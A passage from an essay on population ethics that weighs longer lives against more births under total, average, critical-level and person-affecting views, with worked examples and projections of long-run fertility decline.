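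Judging by whole lives also requires knowing where one life ends and another begins. Thornley imagines a machine that replaces some of Emile's cells with those of another person, Leah. Emile has a welfare of 5 before entering, and whoever comes out has a welfare of 4. With a critical level of 4, this is worth 9 − 4 = 5 if it is all one life, which is better than an unaltered life with a welfare of 8 (worth 4). If the person who comes out is someone new, it is worth only (5 − 4) + (4 − 4) = 1, which is worse than an unaltered life with a welfare of 6 (worth 2). At some setting of the machine, a difference of a few cells and faint memories would change the value from 5 to 1.

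A defender could subtract the second critical level gradually as Emile becomes less like himself. Thornley thinks this still leaves strange cases. Suppose a scientist can create either an exact copy of Tutankhamun or a new person who would have a slightly better life. On the critical-level view, creating the copy is better if it resumes the pharaoh's old life, because the critical level for that life has already been subtracted. Thornley concludes that such cases favour the total view.

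The problem is less far-fetched for people who live 1,000 years and gradually forget their early centuries. If each such life counted as ten successive lives, the long-lived population's value would fall from 9.6 trillion to 6 trillion. If every 80 years counted as a new life, the population's value would be 5 trillion, the same as the short-lived population's.

### How long a dynasty should last

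In *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, Nakano and Nishimura (2026) use a critical level to work out how many generations should exist. In their model, each generation lives for one period and is exactly at the critical level if it consumes one unit of resources. Its contribution is the natural logarithm of its consumption, so a generation that consumes two units adds 0.69 and one that consumes half a unit subtracts 0.69.

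In the simplest case, resources are fixed at 150 units. The best plan is to share them equally among 55 generations, at about 2.7 units each, and then have no more children. A 56th generation could still live above the critical level, but giving it a share would take more value from the others than it added. Nakano and Nishimura call this "altruistic termination".

In an economy that produces goods, whether and when the dynasty should end is extremely sensitive to the assumptions. In one case without discounting, it should end after 118 generations if a 1% increase in capital raises output by 0.991%, but go on forever if the same increase raises output by 0.992%. No forecast could be precise enough to distinguish these values, so the model is more useful for showing how a critical level works than for choosing an end date.

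The model does not cover how long each person should live. If its periods were centuries in one long life, a critical level per life would apply only once, so a later century could be worth living through even if it was too poor to justify a new generation. With a critical level per century, the original result would still hold.

### The average view and people in the past

The average view has a sadistic conclusion of its own. Suppose 10 billion people each have a lifetime welfare of 1,000. Adding another 10 billion people with 500 good years each would lower the average to 750. Adding 1 billion people with a lifetime welfare of −500 would lower it only to about 864, so adding the tormented people is better on the average view. Arrhenius mentions another case, in which the average view implies that adding very bad lives improves the world. If everyone has a lifetime welfare of −100, adding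 people at −90 raises the average.

It also matters whose welfare enters the average. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, apply the view to everyone who ever lives, including people who are already dead. For illustration, suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average lifetime welfare of 30:

| People added | Average among them | Average including the past |
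|---|---|---|
| 125 billion living 80 years | 80 | 58 |
| 10 billion living 1,000 years | 1,000 | 118 |
| 20 billion living 900 years | 900 | 175 |

Including the past greatly narrows the gap between the short-lived and long-lived populations without changing their ranking, but it does change the ranking of the last two rows. Although the 20 billion people live slightly shorter lives than the 10 billion, there are twice as many of them, so they raise the low average of the past more.

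Budolfson and Spears generalise this. If future people will be better off than past people, a larger future population can raise the average over all of history even if everyone in it is slightly worse off than they would otherwise have been. The average view therefore gives less reason to avoid births than it first appears to. But it also makes the value of a child born today depend on how well people lived thousands of years ago, which seems irrelevant. The total and critical-level views avoid this because past lives contribute the same amount to every option.

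Including the past can even lead the average view to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose the 100 billion past lives had instead averaged −100. Adding 10 billion people with a welfare of 1,000 each would bring the average up to exactly zero, but adding more than 10 trillion people with a welfare of 1 each would bring it above zero. Budolfson and Spears prove that a wide range of theories, including critical-level views, have similar implications, and conclude that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not a reasonable test of a theory.

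### Giving extra weight to bad lives

Many people think that a terrible life counts against an outcome more than a correspondingly good life counts in its favor. One way to reflect this is to give extra weight to lives with negative lifetime welfare.

Kuruc and Manley argue that longer lives do well under average and critical-level views. They compare a life to a hand of cards in which diamonds count as negative and the other suits as positive. A hand of three cards can easily have a negative total, but a hand of thirty almost never does. If most experiences are good, a longer life leaves more time for good experiences to outweigh a bad stretch.

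Suppose each decade of life has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10, independently of the other decades. About 5.8% of 80-year lives would then be bad overall, compared with 1.7% of lives in the long-lived population, where most of the bad lives end within their first century. The long-lived population also has fewer births, which widens the gap in the number of bad lives. Over a thousand years, about 7.2 billion people would have bad lives in the short-lived population and about 170 million in the long-lived one.

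This depends on bad decades being independent of one another. Depression, chronic pain and poverty can last for most of a life, and a longer life may only prolong them. If 5% of people had bad years throughout their lives, each worth −1, the short-lived population would have 6.25 billion people with a lifetime welfare of −80 each, and the long-lived one would have 500 million with −1,000 each. The total suffering would be the same, but if doubling the suffering in a life makes it more than twice as bad, the long-lived population would be worse.

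Some philosophers give suffering absolute priority. Knutsson (2024) favours Clark Wolf's theory, which ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain and uses other principles only to break ties. If ageing causes misery, ending ageing is better on this theory, as long as the extra centuries of life don't contain even more misery. But Knutsson also thinks the best possible population is zero, because some people's happiness can never make up for others' suffering. This view supports longer lives only where they contain less suffering.

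### Does the case for longer lives survive fewer births?

Kuruc and Manley claim that delaying ageing is good on a wide range of theories because it adds good years without adding people. Average and critical-level views, like person-affecting views, value this more than adding the same years through extra births. The claim also matters to people who are unsure which theory is right.

But they hold births fixed. If births fall instead to keep the population constant, longer lives add no years in total.

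| View | Same births | Same population |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Long lives better | Tie |
| Average lifetime welfare | Long lives better | Long lives better |
| Critical level of 40 per life | Long lives better | Long lives better |
| Critical level of 0.5 per year | Long lives better | Tie |
| Square root of lifetime welfare | Long lives better | Short lives better |

The last row uses the weighting from Lewis's argument for shorter lives. With the same number of births, long lives have a value of about 4.0 trillion and short lives about 1.1 trillion. With the same population size instead, the value of the long lives falls to about 0.3 trillion.

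Kuruc and Manley's claim is therefore convincing when births stay the same, but weaker when they fall. Someone unsure whether to accept the total view or a critical level per life would still lean towards long lives if all years were equally good, because long lives would tie with short ones on the total view and be better on the critical-level view. If later years were slightly worse, long lives would be worse on the total view, and the answer would depend on how much confidence the person had in each theory.

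## Weighing people who already exist against people not yet born

Most people think that a villager who dies at 80 loses something and that a child who is never conceived does not, though both miss out on years of life in some sense. The total, average and critical-level views cannot account for this difference, because on these views the value of an outcome depends only on how many lives it contains and how good those lives are.

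Broome gives the usual argument that a child who is never conceived loses nothing, in a passage that Arrhenius quotes. If living were better for a person than never living, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, argues that the utilitarian principle "Everyone should be as happy as possible" means that anyone who exists should be as happy as possible, and that it doesn't follow that we should create as many happy people as possible.

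Broome's argument also implies that a life of pure agony isn't worse for someone than never existing, yet nearly everyone thinks we have a reason not to create such a life. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, explains this reason by saying that the life would be bad for the person without being worse for them than never existing. A happy life can then be good for a person in the same way. McMahan concludes that we have some reason to create happy people, but a weaker one than our reason not to create miserable people. *Population Ethics* warns that counting the good of existing in full could easily lead us back to the total view.

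The philosopher Galen Strawson denies that even the villager loses anything. As MacLean reports, Strawson thinks a future we don't live to experience was never ours, so death doesn't deprive us of it, just as a piece of string isn't deprived of extra length. Few people will accept this, because it would apply equally to someone who dies at 20.

### How the years divide

In the first 1,000 years, the short-lived and long-lived populations both contain 10 trillion years of life, but different people live them:

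| First 1,000 years | Short-lived | Long-lived |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived by people alive at the start | 0.4 trillion | 6.3 trillion |
| Years lived by people born later | 9.6 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| Number of people born later | 125 billion | 10 billion |

On average, founders live about 632 of the 1,000 years in the long-lived population, compared with 40 in the short-lived one.

If a year of a new person's life counts half as much as a year of a founder's, the short-lived population is worth 5.2 trillion and the long-lived one 8.2 trillion. Long lives are then better if their average year is worth more than 0.64. If new people's years count 90% as much, the average year has to be worth more than 0.94.

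Counting years may overstate the founders' claim to them. McMahan holds that how bad a death is for someone depends partly on how closely memory, character and values would have connected them to the life they lost. On this view, an infant loses little by dying, because it has few such connections to its adult self. A founder who is 40 now and might live to 900 could also have few connections to their self at that age. If the connections weakened by 1% a year, a founder's present interest in the rest of their life would be equivalent to about 91 years in the long-lived population and 31 in the short-lived one, which would shrink the gain from a longer life from 960 years to 60. But at 500 the same person would care as much about their next few decades as they did at 40, so this argument weakens the founders' claims today more than their later claims.

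### Subtracting harm from total welfare

Arrhenius examines a view he calls Comparativism, which gives people who exist either way extra weight without ignoring everyone else. Several philosophers, including Julian Savulescu and Nick Bostrom, had suggested it to him in conversation. In its simplest form,

value of an outcome = total welfare − c × total harm.

A person's harm in an outcome is the gap between their welfare in it and the most they could have had in another available outcome. In this technical sense, even a person with an excellent life is harmed if that life could have been slightly better. Someone who doesn't exist in an outcome suffers no harm in it. The constant c sets how much harm matters.

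In the running example, the founders lose 5.9 trillion of the years they could have had in the first millennium if lives are short. If c is 1, the short-lived population is worth 10 − 5.9 = 4.1 trillion, and the long-lived one is worth 10 trillion. With only two options, the view is equivalent to multiplying the welfare of people who exist either way by 1 + c, so setting c at 1 has the same effect as giving new people half weight.

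Comparativism can also favour longer lives for people who don't exist yet. Arrhenius imagines a woman who can have two embryos implanted, producing two people who each live for 100 years, or only one, producing a person who lives for 200 years because of a new therapy. If that person would exist either way, comparativism favours the single long life.

### A cycle and its repair

The view runs into trouble if we compare outcomes two at a time. Suppose there are three groups of people, x, y and z, and each outcome contains two of them:

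| Outcome | Welfare of x | Welfare of y | Welfare of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | Don't exist |
| B | Don't exist | 10 | 5 |
| C | 5 | Don't exist | 10 |

The y-people are worse off in A than in B, and nobody is worse off in B than in A, so B is better than A. For the same reason, C is better than B and A is better than C. This ranking is circular, even though the three outcomes each contain 15 units of welfare and seem equally good.

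Lewis shows that someone who followed such comparisons could end up in an outcome that is worse for everyone in it. Suppose people who exist in both outcomes count only 10% more than others:

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | – | 150 |
| 2 | – | 70 | 79 | 149 |
| 3 | 49 | – | 99 | 148 |
| 4 | 99 | 48 | – | 147 |

Each step lowers the total by 1, but the one person who exists both before and after gains at least 20. The extra 10% on that gain adds at least 2, which outweighs the loss. After three apparent improvements, Ann and Ben are both worse off than they were at the start.

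Arrhenius repairs the view by considering all the options at once and measuring harm against the best of them. If c = 1, outcomes A, B and C are each worth 15 − 5 = 10, so the ranking is no longer circular.

The drawback is that the ranking depends on what else we could have chosen. Suppose a fourth outcome contains only the x-people, with 15 units. They now fall short of their best in both A and C, so A and C drop to 5, while B stays at 10. (Arrhenius says that only C falls behind, but the x-people's loss in A counts too.) Arrhenius doesn't think this dependence is a decisive objection, since what we ought to do depends on our options under other theories as well.

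A stranger result is that an outcome can rank below one in which everybody is worse off. Suppose the same people would have 10 units each in the first outcome and 8 in the second, while different people would have 7 each in the third. The second outcome is worth only 8 − 2 = 6 per person, because its people have 2 units less than they could have had, so it ranks below the third. A modest treatment for ageing could therefore look bad merely because a complete cure was possible.

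Arrhenius suggests measuring harm by expected welfare when the best outcome is unlikely. Suppose an attempt at the best outcome has a 10% chance of success and otherwise leads to the third outcome. The people who could have had 10 units then expect only 0.1 × 10 = 1, so settling for 8 doesn't harm them. But this calculation gives them zero welfare if they never exist, whereas Broome argued that people who never exist have no welfare level at all.

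In Lewis's most damaging example, one person could live alone with 10 units. In each of three alternatives, that person has 11 and three others also exist, one with 10 units and two with 1 each. The alternatives differ only in which of the three gets the 10. If only two of the alternatives are available, each is worth 23 − 9 = 14, because one of the people with 1 unit could have had 10. Living alone is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If the third alternative is also available, both people with 1 unit could have had 10, so each alternative is worth only 23 − 18 = 5. Living alone then ranks best, although nobody benefits from it.

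Measuring harm against the average welfare a person would have across the options fixes this case, but Lewis constructs another in which an outcome with a total welfare of 109 ranks above one with 198. These examples are artificial, but anyone deciding which of many possible children to have faces a similar set of alternatives.

### How much weight to give harm

In Arrhenius's energy policy case, a country can adopt an energy source that lengthens the lives of people alive now but leaves waste that shortens the lives of future people. If the country rejects it, different people will exist in the future and will live as long as people do now. With some illustrative numbers and c at 1:

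| Policy | People alive now | Future people | Total | Harm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 100 | 60 | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Reject | 80 | 80 | 160 | 20 | 140 |

The future people in the first row can't complain about the policy, because they wouldn't exist without it. Comparativism therefore favours adopting it, although rejecting it would give everyone an equally good life. Adopting it would still score higher, at 145, even if the future people had only 45 units. Arrhenius finds this an odd way to support life extension, since the view can favour the outcome with fewer total years of life. A defender could reply that rejecting the policy isn't really equal, because only the people alive now would lose something they could have had.

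Comparativism can also favour short lives at existing people's expense. In one outcome, ten people have 10 units of welfare each, for a value of 100. In the other, the same ten have 1 unit each, and another 200 people also have 1 unit each. Total welfare is then 210, and subtracting the harm to the original ten, 10 × 9 = 90, leaves a value of 120. Comparativism therefore ranks the second outcome higher, even though the ten existing people lose nine tenths of their welfare.

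Raising c only increases the number of extra people needed for the result. With c at 1, more than 180 are enough, and with c at 10, more than 990. Only giving avoiding harm absolute priority over total welfare would rule the result out completely. But then sparing one person a pinprick would justify replacing a vast future population whose lives were excellent with one whose lives were barely worth living.

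Arrhenius sees no acceptable way out of a dilemma for Comparativism. If the view gives harm a small weight, it offers little support for life extension, and if it gives harm overriding weight, it has absurd implications. Masny (2025), in *Extension and replacement*, agrees that it is hard to find a fully convincing reason to prefer longer lives over new ones, and proposes a new account that also covers animals and humanity as a whole.

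The dilemma seems less severe in the running example. Both populations have the same total, so any positive weight favours long lives, and a weight of 1 favours them even if each year of those lives is a third worse. The example with 210 people is a small version of the Repugnant Conclusion, as Arrhenius says, and the total view has the same implication with fewer extra people. The example is a problem for anyone who wants a guarantee that long lives are always better, but a moderate weight can be defended without that guarantee.

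### When nobody exists either way

If two outcomes have nobody in common, neither contains any harm in Comparativism's sense, so the view ranks them by total welfare alone. It therefore treats the short-lived and long-lived populations as equally good. It also implies that for any population whose members live 200 years, a large enough population whose members live 50 years would be better.

This matters more the further ahead we look, because the founders make up a shrinking share of everyone who lives. With c at 1:

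| Period | Founders' share of years in the long-lived population | Long lives are better if their average year is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 63% | 0.64 |
| 10,000 years | 10% | 0.91 |
| 100,000 years | 1% | 0.99 |

The founders' gain stays large but can't exceed 9.6 trillion years, whereas the loss from even a slight fall in the quality of life keeps growing for as long as the population lasts.

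Choices can also affect who will exist, which creates what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A choice can't make someone worse off if they would never have existed otherwise. McMahan gives the example of a woman who could take medication for six weeks before conceiving. She decides not to wait, and her child has almost no sense of smell. Most people think she should have waited, but then she would have had a different child, so her decision didn't make her actual child worse off.

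Not all our intuitions support this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* asks whether someone's parents acted wrongly by having a child together when each would have had a taller, stronger or healthier child with a different partner. Many people would say they didn't.

The problem arises for longer lives as soon as treatments take time to develop. Suppose the short-lived population could start a research programme that would end ageing in 100 years, when everyone now alive will be dead. If the programme had no effect on who was conceived, the same 10 billion people would be alive in 100 years either way. Abandoning it would deprive each of them of 960 years of life, or 9.6 trillion years in total. But a large programme would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. After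 a century, the two futures might have hardly anyone in common. Comparativism would then imply that abandoning the programme does no harm and that the two futures are equally good. It is hard to believe that the value of ending ageing depends on whether the research changed when people conceived.

One reply is to match people by role. The woman's "first child" would have had a better sense of smell if she had waited, whichever child that was. The philosopher Christopher Meacham has developed a view of this kind that matches as many people as possible between outcomes, whether or not they are the same people. Blackford makes a less formal comparison by role in his article for IEET. He accepts that Singer's life-doubling drug would lower average happiness at any moment, but points out that "typical individuals" of the future would have better lives with it.

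If we match the 10 billion people born over 1,000 years in the long-lived population with 10 billion of those born in the short-lived one, each matched short-lived person lives 920 years less than their counterpart. With c at 1, that harm lowers the short-lived population's value from 10 trillion to 0.8 trillion. The other 115 billion short-lived people have no counterpart, so they have no complaint.

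Matching keeps the support for long lives from weakening, but it gives up the idea that made person-affecting views attractive. The villager loses something because he himself would have lived longer. If the "first child" is a different person in each outcome, nobody has gained or lost anything, and we need some other reason to care how well the first child does.

### A turn at life

Lewis defends the opposite view, that possible people have a claim to life, and that the claim is stronger the less life they would otherwise have. He answers Broome by comparing welfare to money in a bank. If you never open an account, you have zero in that bank, although it would be false to say your account is empty. Lewis also argues that a guardian angel choosing for a person's sake would choose a good life over no life, which suggests that never existing is worse for that person.

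The philosopher R. M. Hare defended a similar position. As Davies describes it, Hare held that a couple choosing between two possible children, Andrew and Carol, must consider the interests of both. Hare admitted that if they have Carol, Andrew "does not exist to be harmed", but he still thought Andrew's interests counted.

If possible people have such claims, familiar ideas about fair shares apply to them too. Lewis imagines a burning house with a healthy 80-year-old and a sickly 20-year-old inside. Each would live ten more years, and we can save only one. Most people would save the 20-year-old, who has had much less of life. Some philosophers express this as a right to "fair innings" of about 70 years, after which any more life is a bonus. Lewis prefers to give people gradually less priority as they age. By either standard, someone who has never lived has had the smallest share, so he thinks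 it seems selfish to extend a long and good life at their expense.

The argument depends almost entirely on this extension to people who never exist. Among people who do live, nobody in the short-lived population gets less than 80 years, and only about 8% of the long-lived population do. Applied only to them, the fair-innings rule would require doctors in the long-lived population to treat the young first, but it wouldn't require anyone to die at 80 to make room for others.

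The extended rule also gives the wrong answer in some cases. Lewis concedes that we would rather give a healthy year to a 20-year-old than create an infant who will die at one, even though the infant would otherwise have no life at all. His view that childhood is partly preparation for adulthood could explain this. But then a person's claim to life depends on what they could do with it as well as on how little they have had, and this could sometimes favour people who already exist.

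There is also no natural limit to the number of possible people. If there were a trillion, then over 1,000 years the short-lived population would give 12.5% of them a life and the long-lived one 1%. The real number is vastly larger, so almost no possible people would get a turn in either case. Lewis can still say that it is better for more people to get a turn. But it is harder to see everyone who never lives as a victim of unfairness, because every couple who used contraception would then add to the number of victims.

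### What we owe to living people

A doctor can give a 300-year-old patient another century of life, but knows that if the patient dies, a new person will be born and live an equally good century. The total view ranks these outcomes as equal, but most people would think the doctor must treat the patient. We can accept both judgements if duties don't always depend on which outcome is better. Doctors owe treatment to their patients, as parents owe care to the children they already have, and neither owes anything to someone who will never exist.

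MacLean prefers a constant population with shorter lives, but he doesn't want to stop anyone from living longer. He says that we don't kill people to make room for others, and that parents love a particular child and don't see that child as a container for welfare. A strict utilitarian would reject this separation between judging an outcome better and acting to bring it about, because on that theory our only basic duty is to bring about the best outcome.

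Han and de Magalhães base much of their case on such duties. They say we owe health care to people whose suffering is real and immediate, and note that nobody bans cancer treatment because it might raise the population. If the population had to stop growing, they would rather prevent births than withhold treatment.

They connect this with person-affecting views, but a duty to the living has an advantage over those views. In 500 years the living will include many people who don't exist yet, and doctors will owe them treatment too. The support for longer lives therefore doesn't weaken as the founders die, or depend on whether the same people would have existed under a different policy.

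Even if we have a duty to provide existing treatments, we still have to decide how much to spend on developing new ones. De Grey thinks there is no moral distinction between shortening a life and failing to extend it. Arrhenius notes that if this were true, we would be complicit in the mass murder of old people. Han and de Magalhães make the milder claim that letting people decline is no longer morally neutral once we can develop ways to prevent it. MacLean replies that public money should go to other things, such as reducing child mortality, even if every healthy 80-year-old would like another 20 years. His reply is reasonable when budgets are tight, but it would not justify withholding a cheap treatment that already works.

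Living people also have an interest in becoming parents. In Public Ethics Radio's *Larry Temkin on Extending Human Lifespans* (2008), Temkin says that for many people, the relationship with their children is one of the richest sources of value in life. He imagines someone 10,000 years old whose children were born 8,000 years ago, and thinks much of that value would have disappeared. Parents in the long-lived population could know their adult children for centuries. But waiting a long time for a first child, and spending only a small part of life raising one, could be a serious loss to the same people who gain from longer lives.

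## Judging a population that keeps shrinking

A constant population keeps having children for as long as it lasts, however few each year, but if a population shrinks at a steady rate, only a limited number of people will ever be born into it. If there are B births this year and the number falls by a fraction h each year, births from this year on total B ÷ h.

The shrinking population starts with 5 million births and 10 million deaths a year, and births fall by 0.05% a year. Its future births therefore total 5 million ÷ 0.0005 = 10 billion. The long-lived population has that many births every 1,000 years.

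The decline is this slow because so few people die. Even if births stopped, a population with a life expectancy of 1,000 years would shrink by only 0.1% a year. The projections that worry demographers are about short-lived populations, which can shrink much faster.

### Thirty billion more births

Geruso and Spears estimate in *With a Whimper* that fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born if the whole world settled at the fertility the United States had in 2020, 1.66 children per woman. About 120 billion people have been born so far.

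The figures come from *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024), which follows the United Nations' medium projection to 2100, without migration. After that, each country's fertility rises or falls by 3% every five years until it reaches 1.66, and life expectancy climbs to 100. These assumptions give 26 billion more births. Raising life expectancy to 120 instead makes little difference, because the extra years come after childbearing.

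A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If women have 1.66 children on average and replacement takes 2.05, each generation is 81% as large as the one before. If the next generation has 3.9 billion people (130 million births a year for 30 years), that generation and all later ones total 3.9 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 20 billion. The full projection is higher because world fertility doesn't fall to 1.66 until after 2100.

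Geruso and Spears repeat the exercise for other fertility rates:

| Long-run children per woman | Where fertility is now about that level | Share of all births already past | Births fall below 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 77% | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 82% | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 85% | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 86% | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 86% | 2270 |

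They conclude that the exact fertility rate hardly matters as long as it is well below two. That is true of the lower rows, partly because all five scenarios are identical until 2100. But the rate matters a great deal closer to replacement. The first row implies about 35 billion more births, while the rough calculation above gives 160 billion at 2.0 children per woman.

The estimate has barely changed since. *After the Spike* (Spears and Geruso, 2025) assumes 1.6 children per woman and estimates fewer than 150 billion births in all of history. It dates the peak in annual births to 2012, when 146 million children were born.

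A shrinking population needn't seem strange to the people in it. In the book's example of a society with 1.6 children per couple, 43% of adults have two children and 19% have none. In its example of a stable society, 45% have two and 10% have none.

### Counting people or counting years

The shrinking population has fewer births ahead of it than the world in that projection, but far more life:

| Future | Births still to come | Years of life still to come |
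|---|---|---|
| Short lives, US fertility | 30 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| Shrinking population | 10 billion | 20 trillion |

The first row is based on lives of 80 years and leaves out the roughly 0.4 trillion years remaining to people already alive. In the second row, the founders live half of the 20 trillion years. Even without the founders' years, the shrinking population has about four times as many years ahead as the short-lived world.

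Whether humanity is nearly over therefore depends on whether we count births or years lived. Suppose the 120 billion people born so far lived 30 years on average, for a total of 3.6 trillion years. If the population shrinks as described, 92% of all births would already be in the past, but only 15% of all years lived.

The total view ranks populations by their total welfare. At one unit of welfare a year, that total is the figure in the second column, so the shrinking population ranks far higher. Someone who cares about how many people get to live would choose the 30 billion. Lewis's square-root weighting, which strongly favoured shorter lives earlier, slightly favours the long ones here. Ten billion lives of 1,000 years have a value of about 316 billion, and 30 billion lives of 80 years have a value of about 268 billion.

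### The decline itself

That comparison mixes two differences, since one future has longer lives and the other has more births. To judge decline alone, we have to compare the shrinking population with one where people live just as long but births keep up with deaths.

On the total view, decline is a loss that grows with time:

| Period | Years lived, constant | Years lived, shrinking | Value a year in the shrinking population needs to make up the loss |
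|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 10 trillion | 7.9 trillion | 1.27 |
| 10,000 years | 100 trillion | 19.9 trillion | 5 |
| 100,000 years | 1,000 trillion | 20 trillion | 50 |

More space and resources per person might make life 27% better. It is hard to see how they could make it 50 times better.

The figures in the later rows apply only if the constant population survives that long. If each population had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wiped out by a catastrophe each year, the expected total would be 10 trillion years of life for the constant population and 6.7 trillion for the shrinking one. At 1 in 10,000, the totals would be 100 trillion and 16.7 trillion. On the total view, the loss from decline is therefore greater when other catastrophes are less likely.

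The decline is also a loss on the critical-level view, although that view favoured fewer births in the earlier comparisons, where fewer births left the total number of years lived unchanged. Here each missing birth removes 1,000 years of life, which is a loss of 960 after subtracting a critical level of 40. The decline would be an improvement only if the critical level were above 1,000. For lives of 80 years, a critical level of 40 halves the loss from each missing birth, and a level above 80 turns it into a gain.

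On the average view, the decline makes no difference if we count only future people, because they live 1,000 years on average either way. It does matter if we also count past people. In the earlier illustration, 10 billion long lives raised the average over all of history to 118 years, and 100 billion would raise it to 515.

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) cites a general result that when the rest of the population is very large, the average view behaves like a critical-level view whose level is the average welfare of everyone else. If "everyone else" includes all the wild animals that have ever lived, that average might be below zero, in which case any human life worth living would raise it. The average view can therefore imply that decline is neutral or very bad, depending on whose welfare is averaged.

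Person-affecting views give the least reason to object to the shrinking population. The founders live just as long in both populations, and those who are never born are not worse off. On a view that gives no weight to new people, the decline matters only if it affects people who exist anyway, for example because they wanted more children than they had. Neither population harms anyone by making their life shorter than it could have been, so Comparativism ranks the two by total welfare, which makes the constant one better.

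*A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (2024) argues that every person-affecting view has implausible implications in some cases, and that governments should therefore do more to prevent extinction. Mogensen also describes a reason to care about extinction that doesn't involve counting lives. Humanity might itself be something valuable that we should conserve. On that view, extinction would matter a lot, even though a fall to one billion people might not.

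All this assumes that most lives are good. The philosopher David Benatar, whom Mogensen quotes, thinks it would be better "if there were no more people", so his objection would be that the population shrinks too slowly.

### Extinction from small numbers

Geruso and Spears argue that smaller populations are easier to wipe out. Suppose an asteroid will kill everyone unless people pay to deflect it. Deflecting it costs the same whether there are 10 billion people or 10 million. If incomes per person are equal, a 0.1% tax on the larger population raises twice as much as a 50% tax on the smaller one. A small population would also have fewer specialists, such as the molecular biologists who develop vaccines.

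The argument covers only threats that don't depend on population size. Geruso and Spears acknowledge that other threats may become more or less likely with more people. Humanity has also survived with only about 5 million people, the number alive ten thousand years ago according to *After the Spike*. But those people lived off the land and didn't depend on factories that need millions of customers, and they couldn't have deflected an asteroid.

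At a steady rate of decline h, a population takes ln(1,000) ÷ h, or about 6.9 ÷ h years, to fall to a thousandth of its size:

| Population falls from 10 billion to | At 0.05% a year | At 0.83% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4,600 years | 280 years |
| 100 million | 9,200 years | 555 years |
| 10 million | 13,800 years | 830 years |

The second rate is roughly that of a short-lived population with 1.6 children per woman. A population shrinking that fast has a few centuries to change course, while the long-lived population has longer than all of recorded history.

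By the time the shrinking population is down to 10 million, 99.9% of the years its members will ever live are already in the past. If the decline was going to continue anyway, extinction at that point would remove only the last 0.1%. But small numbers also endanger the chance of a recovery, which could be worth far more. If women could still have children at any age and had one each century, 10 million people would become 10 billion again in about 2,000 years.

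Even if fertility returns to replacement, Spears and colleagues find that each year of delay makes the final population about 0.7% smaller. The population would settle at about 8 billion if world fertility started rising in 2125, but could settle at 2 to 4 billion if the rise started in 2175, after a period of very low fertility. *After the Spike* puts the loss at 8% per decade of delay. In the shrinking population, the loss from a decade's delay is 0.5%.

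However, a decline of 0.5% per decade is also easy to ignore, because nobody would notice it in an ordinary year. A society with thousands of years to respond might put off responding indefinitely.

### Would the decline last?

One objection is that nobody can forecast fertility centuries ahead. The Conversation's *What pronatalists get wrong about population data* explains that most population scientists avoid projections beyond 100 years because such projections are usually wrong. Even for 2050, the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) gives a range from 8.9 billion to more than 10 billion people. In 2004 the United Nations expected the world's population to settle eventually at about 9 billion, although fertility in Europe already made that assumption doubtful.

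Geruso and Spears point out that the UN's 1968 projection for 2000 was off by only 4.6%, but that is little evidence about the accuracy of projections for 2300, because most of the people alive in 2000 were born before 1968 or had parents who were. Their better reply is that they are calculating what would happen if fertility stayed at levels that are now common, not making a forecast. *After the Spike* says that nobody should expect the decline to continue down to the last couple. Something would happen first, perhaps a catastrophe or a collapse into the kind of poverty in which people used to have many children.

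Fertility may not recover without a disaster. *After the Spike* counts 26 countries where women born in some year since 1950 averaged fewer than 1.9 children over their lives. In none of them has the average since returned to replacement, the level that would keep the population stable. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) adds that policies to encourage births can raise the fertility rate in a given year without much changing how many children women have over their lives. It cites a forecast that gives a 90% chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2300.

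This is good evidence against expecting a recovery soon. It is weaker evidence about the next thousand years, because the 26 countries went through many of the same changes at about the same time, and none of them has had low fertility for more than a few generations.

High-fertility groups might also outgrow everyone else. Collins (2018) and others base this on the heritability of fertility, since children of large families tend to have large families themselves. *How Long Will Population Fall?* reports their estimate that this would raise world fertility in 2100 from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman.

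*Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* argues that high-fertility groups will not necessarily keep a population growing, because too few children may keep their parents' preference for large families and because fertility is falling in these groups too. Geruso and Spears cite an estimate that differences between families raise average fertility by only about 4% in countries where it is below three children per woman. They also cite a simulation in which a group with persistently high fertility takes about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population.

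Suppose 1% of the shrinking population belongs to a group whose women have a child every century, and their children do the same. The group grows by 0.35% a year while everyone else declines by 0.05%, so the total population stops falling after about 660 years, at 8.1 billion. A reversal that late would save few of the people in Geruso and Spears's projection, but it would come early in the shrinking population's 13,800-year decline. If four fifths of the group's children adopted the majority's habits, the group wouldn't grow. The decline can therefore last 13,800 years only if no such group ever retains enough of its children to keep growing, which is a strong assumption over so long a period.

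Raising children could also become cheaper, since housing might cost less as the population shrinks and machines might take over some of the child care. Geruso and Spears doubt that cost is the main obstacle, because fertility has fallen while incomes have risen. Sweden spends about twice as large a share of its income on family benefits as the United States, yet both countries averaged 1.70 children per woman in 2019. Cheaper housing and child care wouldn't give parents back the careers and free time they give up, although a very long life might leave them time for both.

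### The case for fewer people

Some people would welcome a smaller population. Cafaro (2026), in *A new definition of global overpopulation, explained and applied*, calls the world overpopulated if two conditions hold. People must be seriously damaging the ecosystems that future generations need, or threatening a mass extinction of other species. Human numbers must also be part of the cause, so that a smaller population would make us significantly more likely to avoid the damage.

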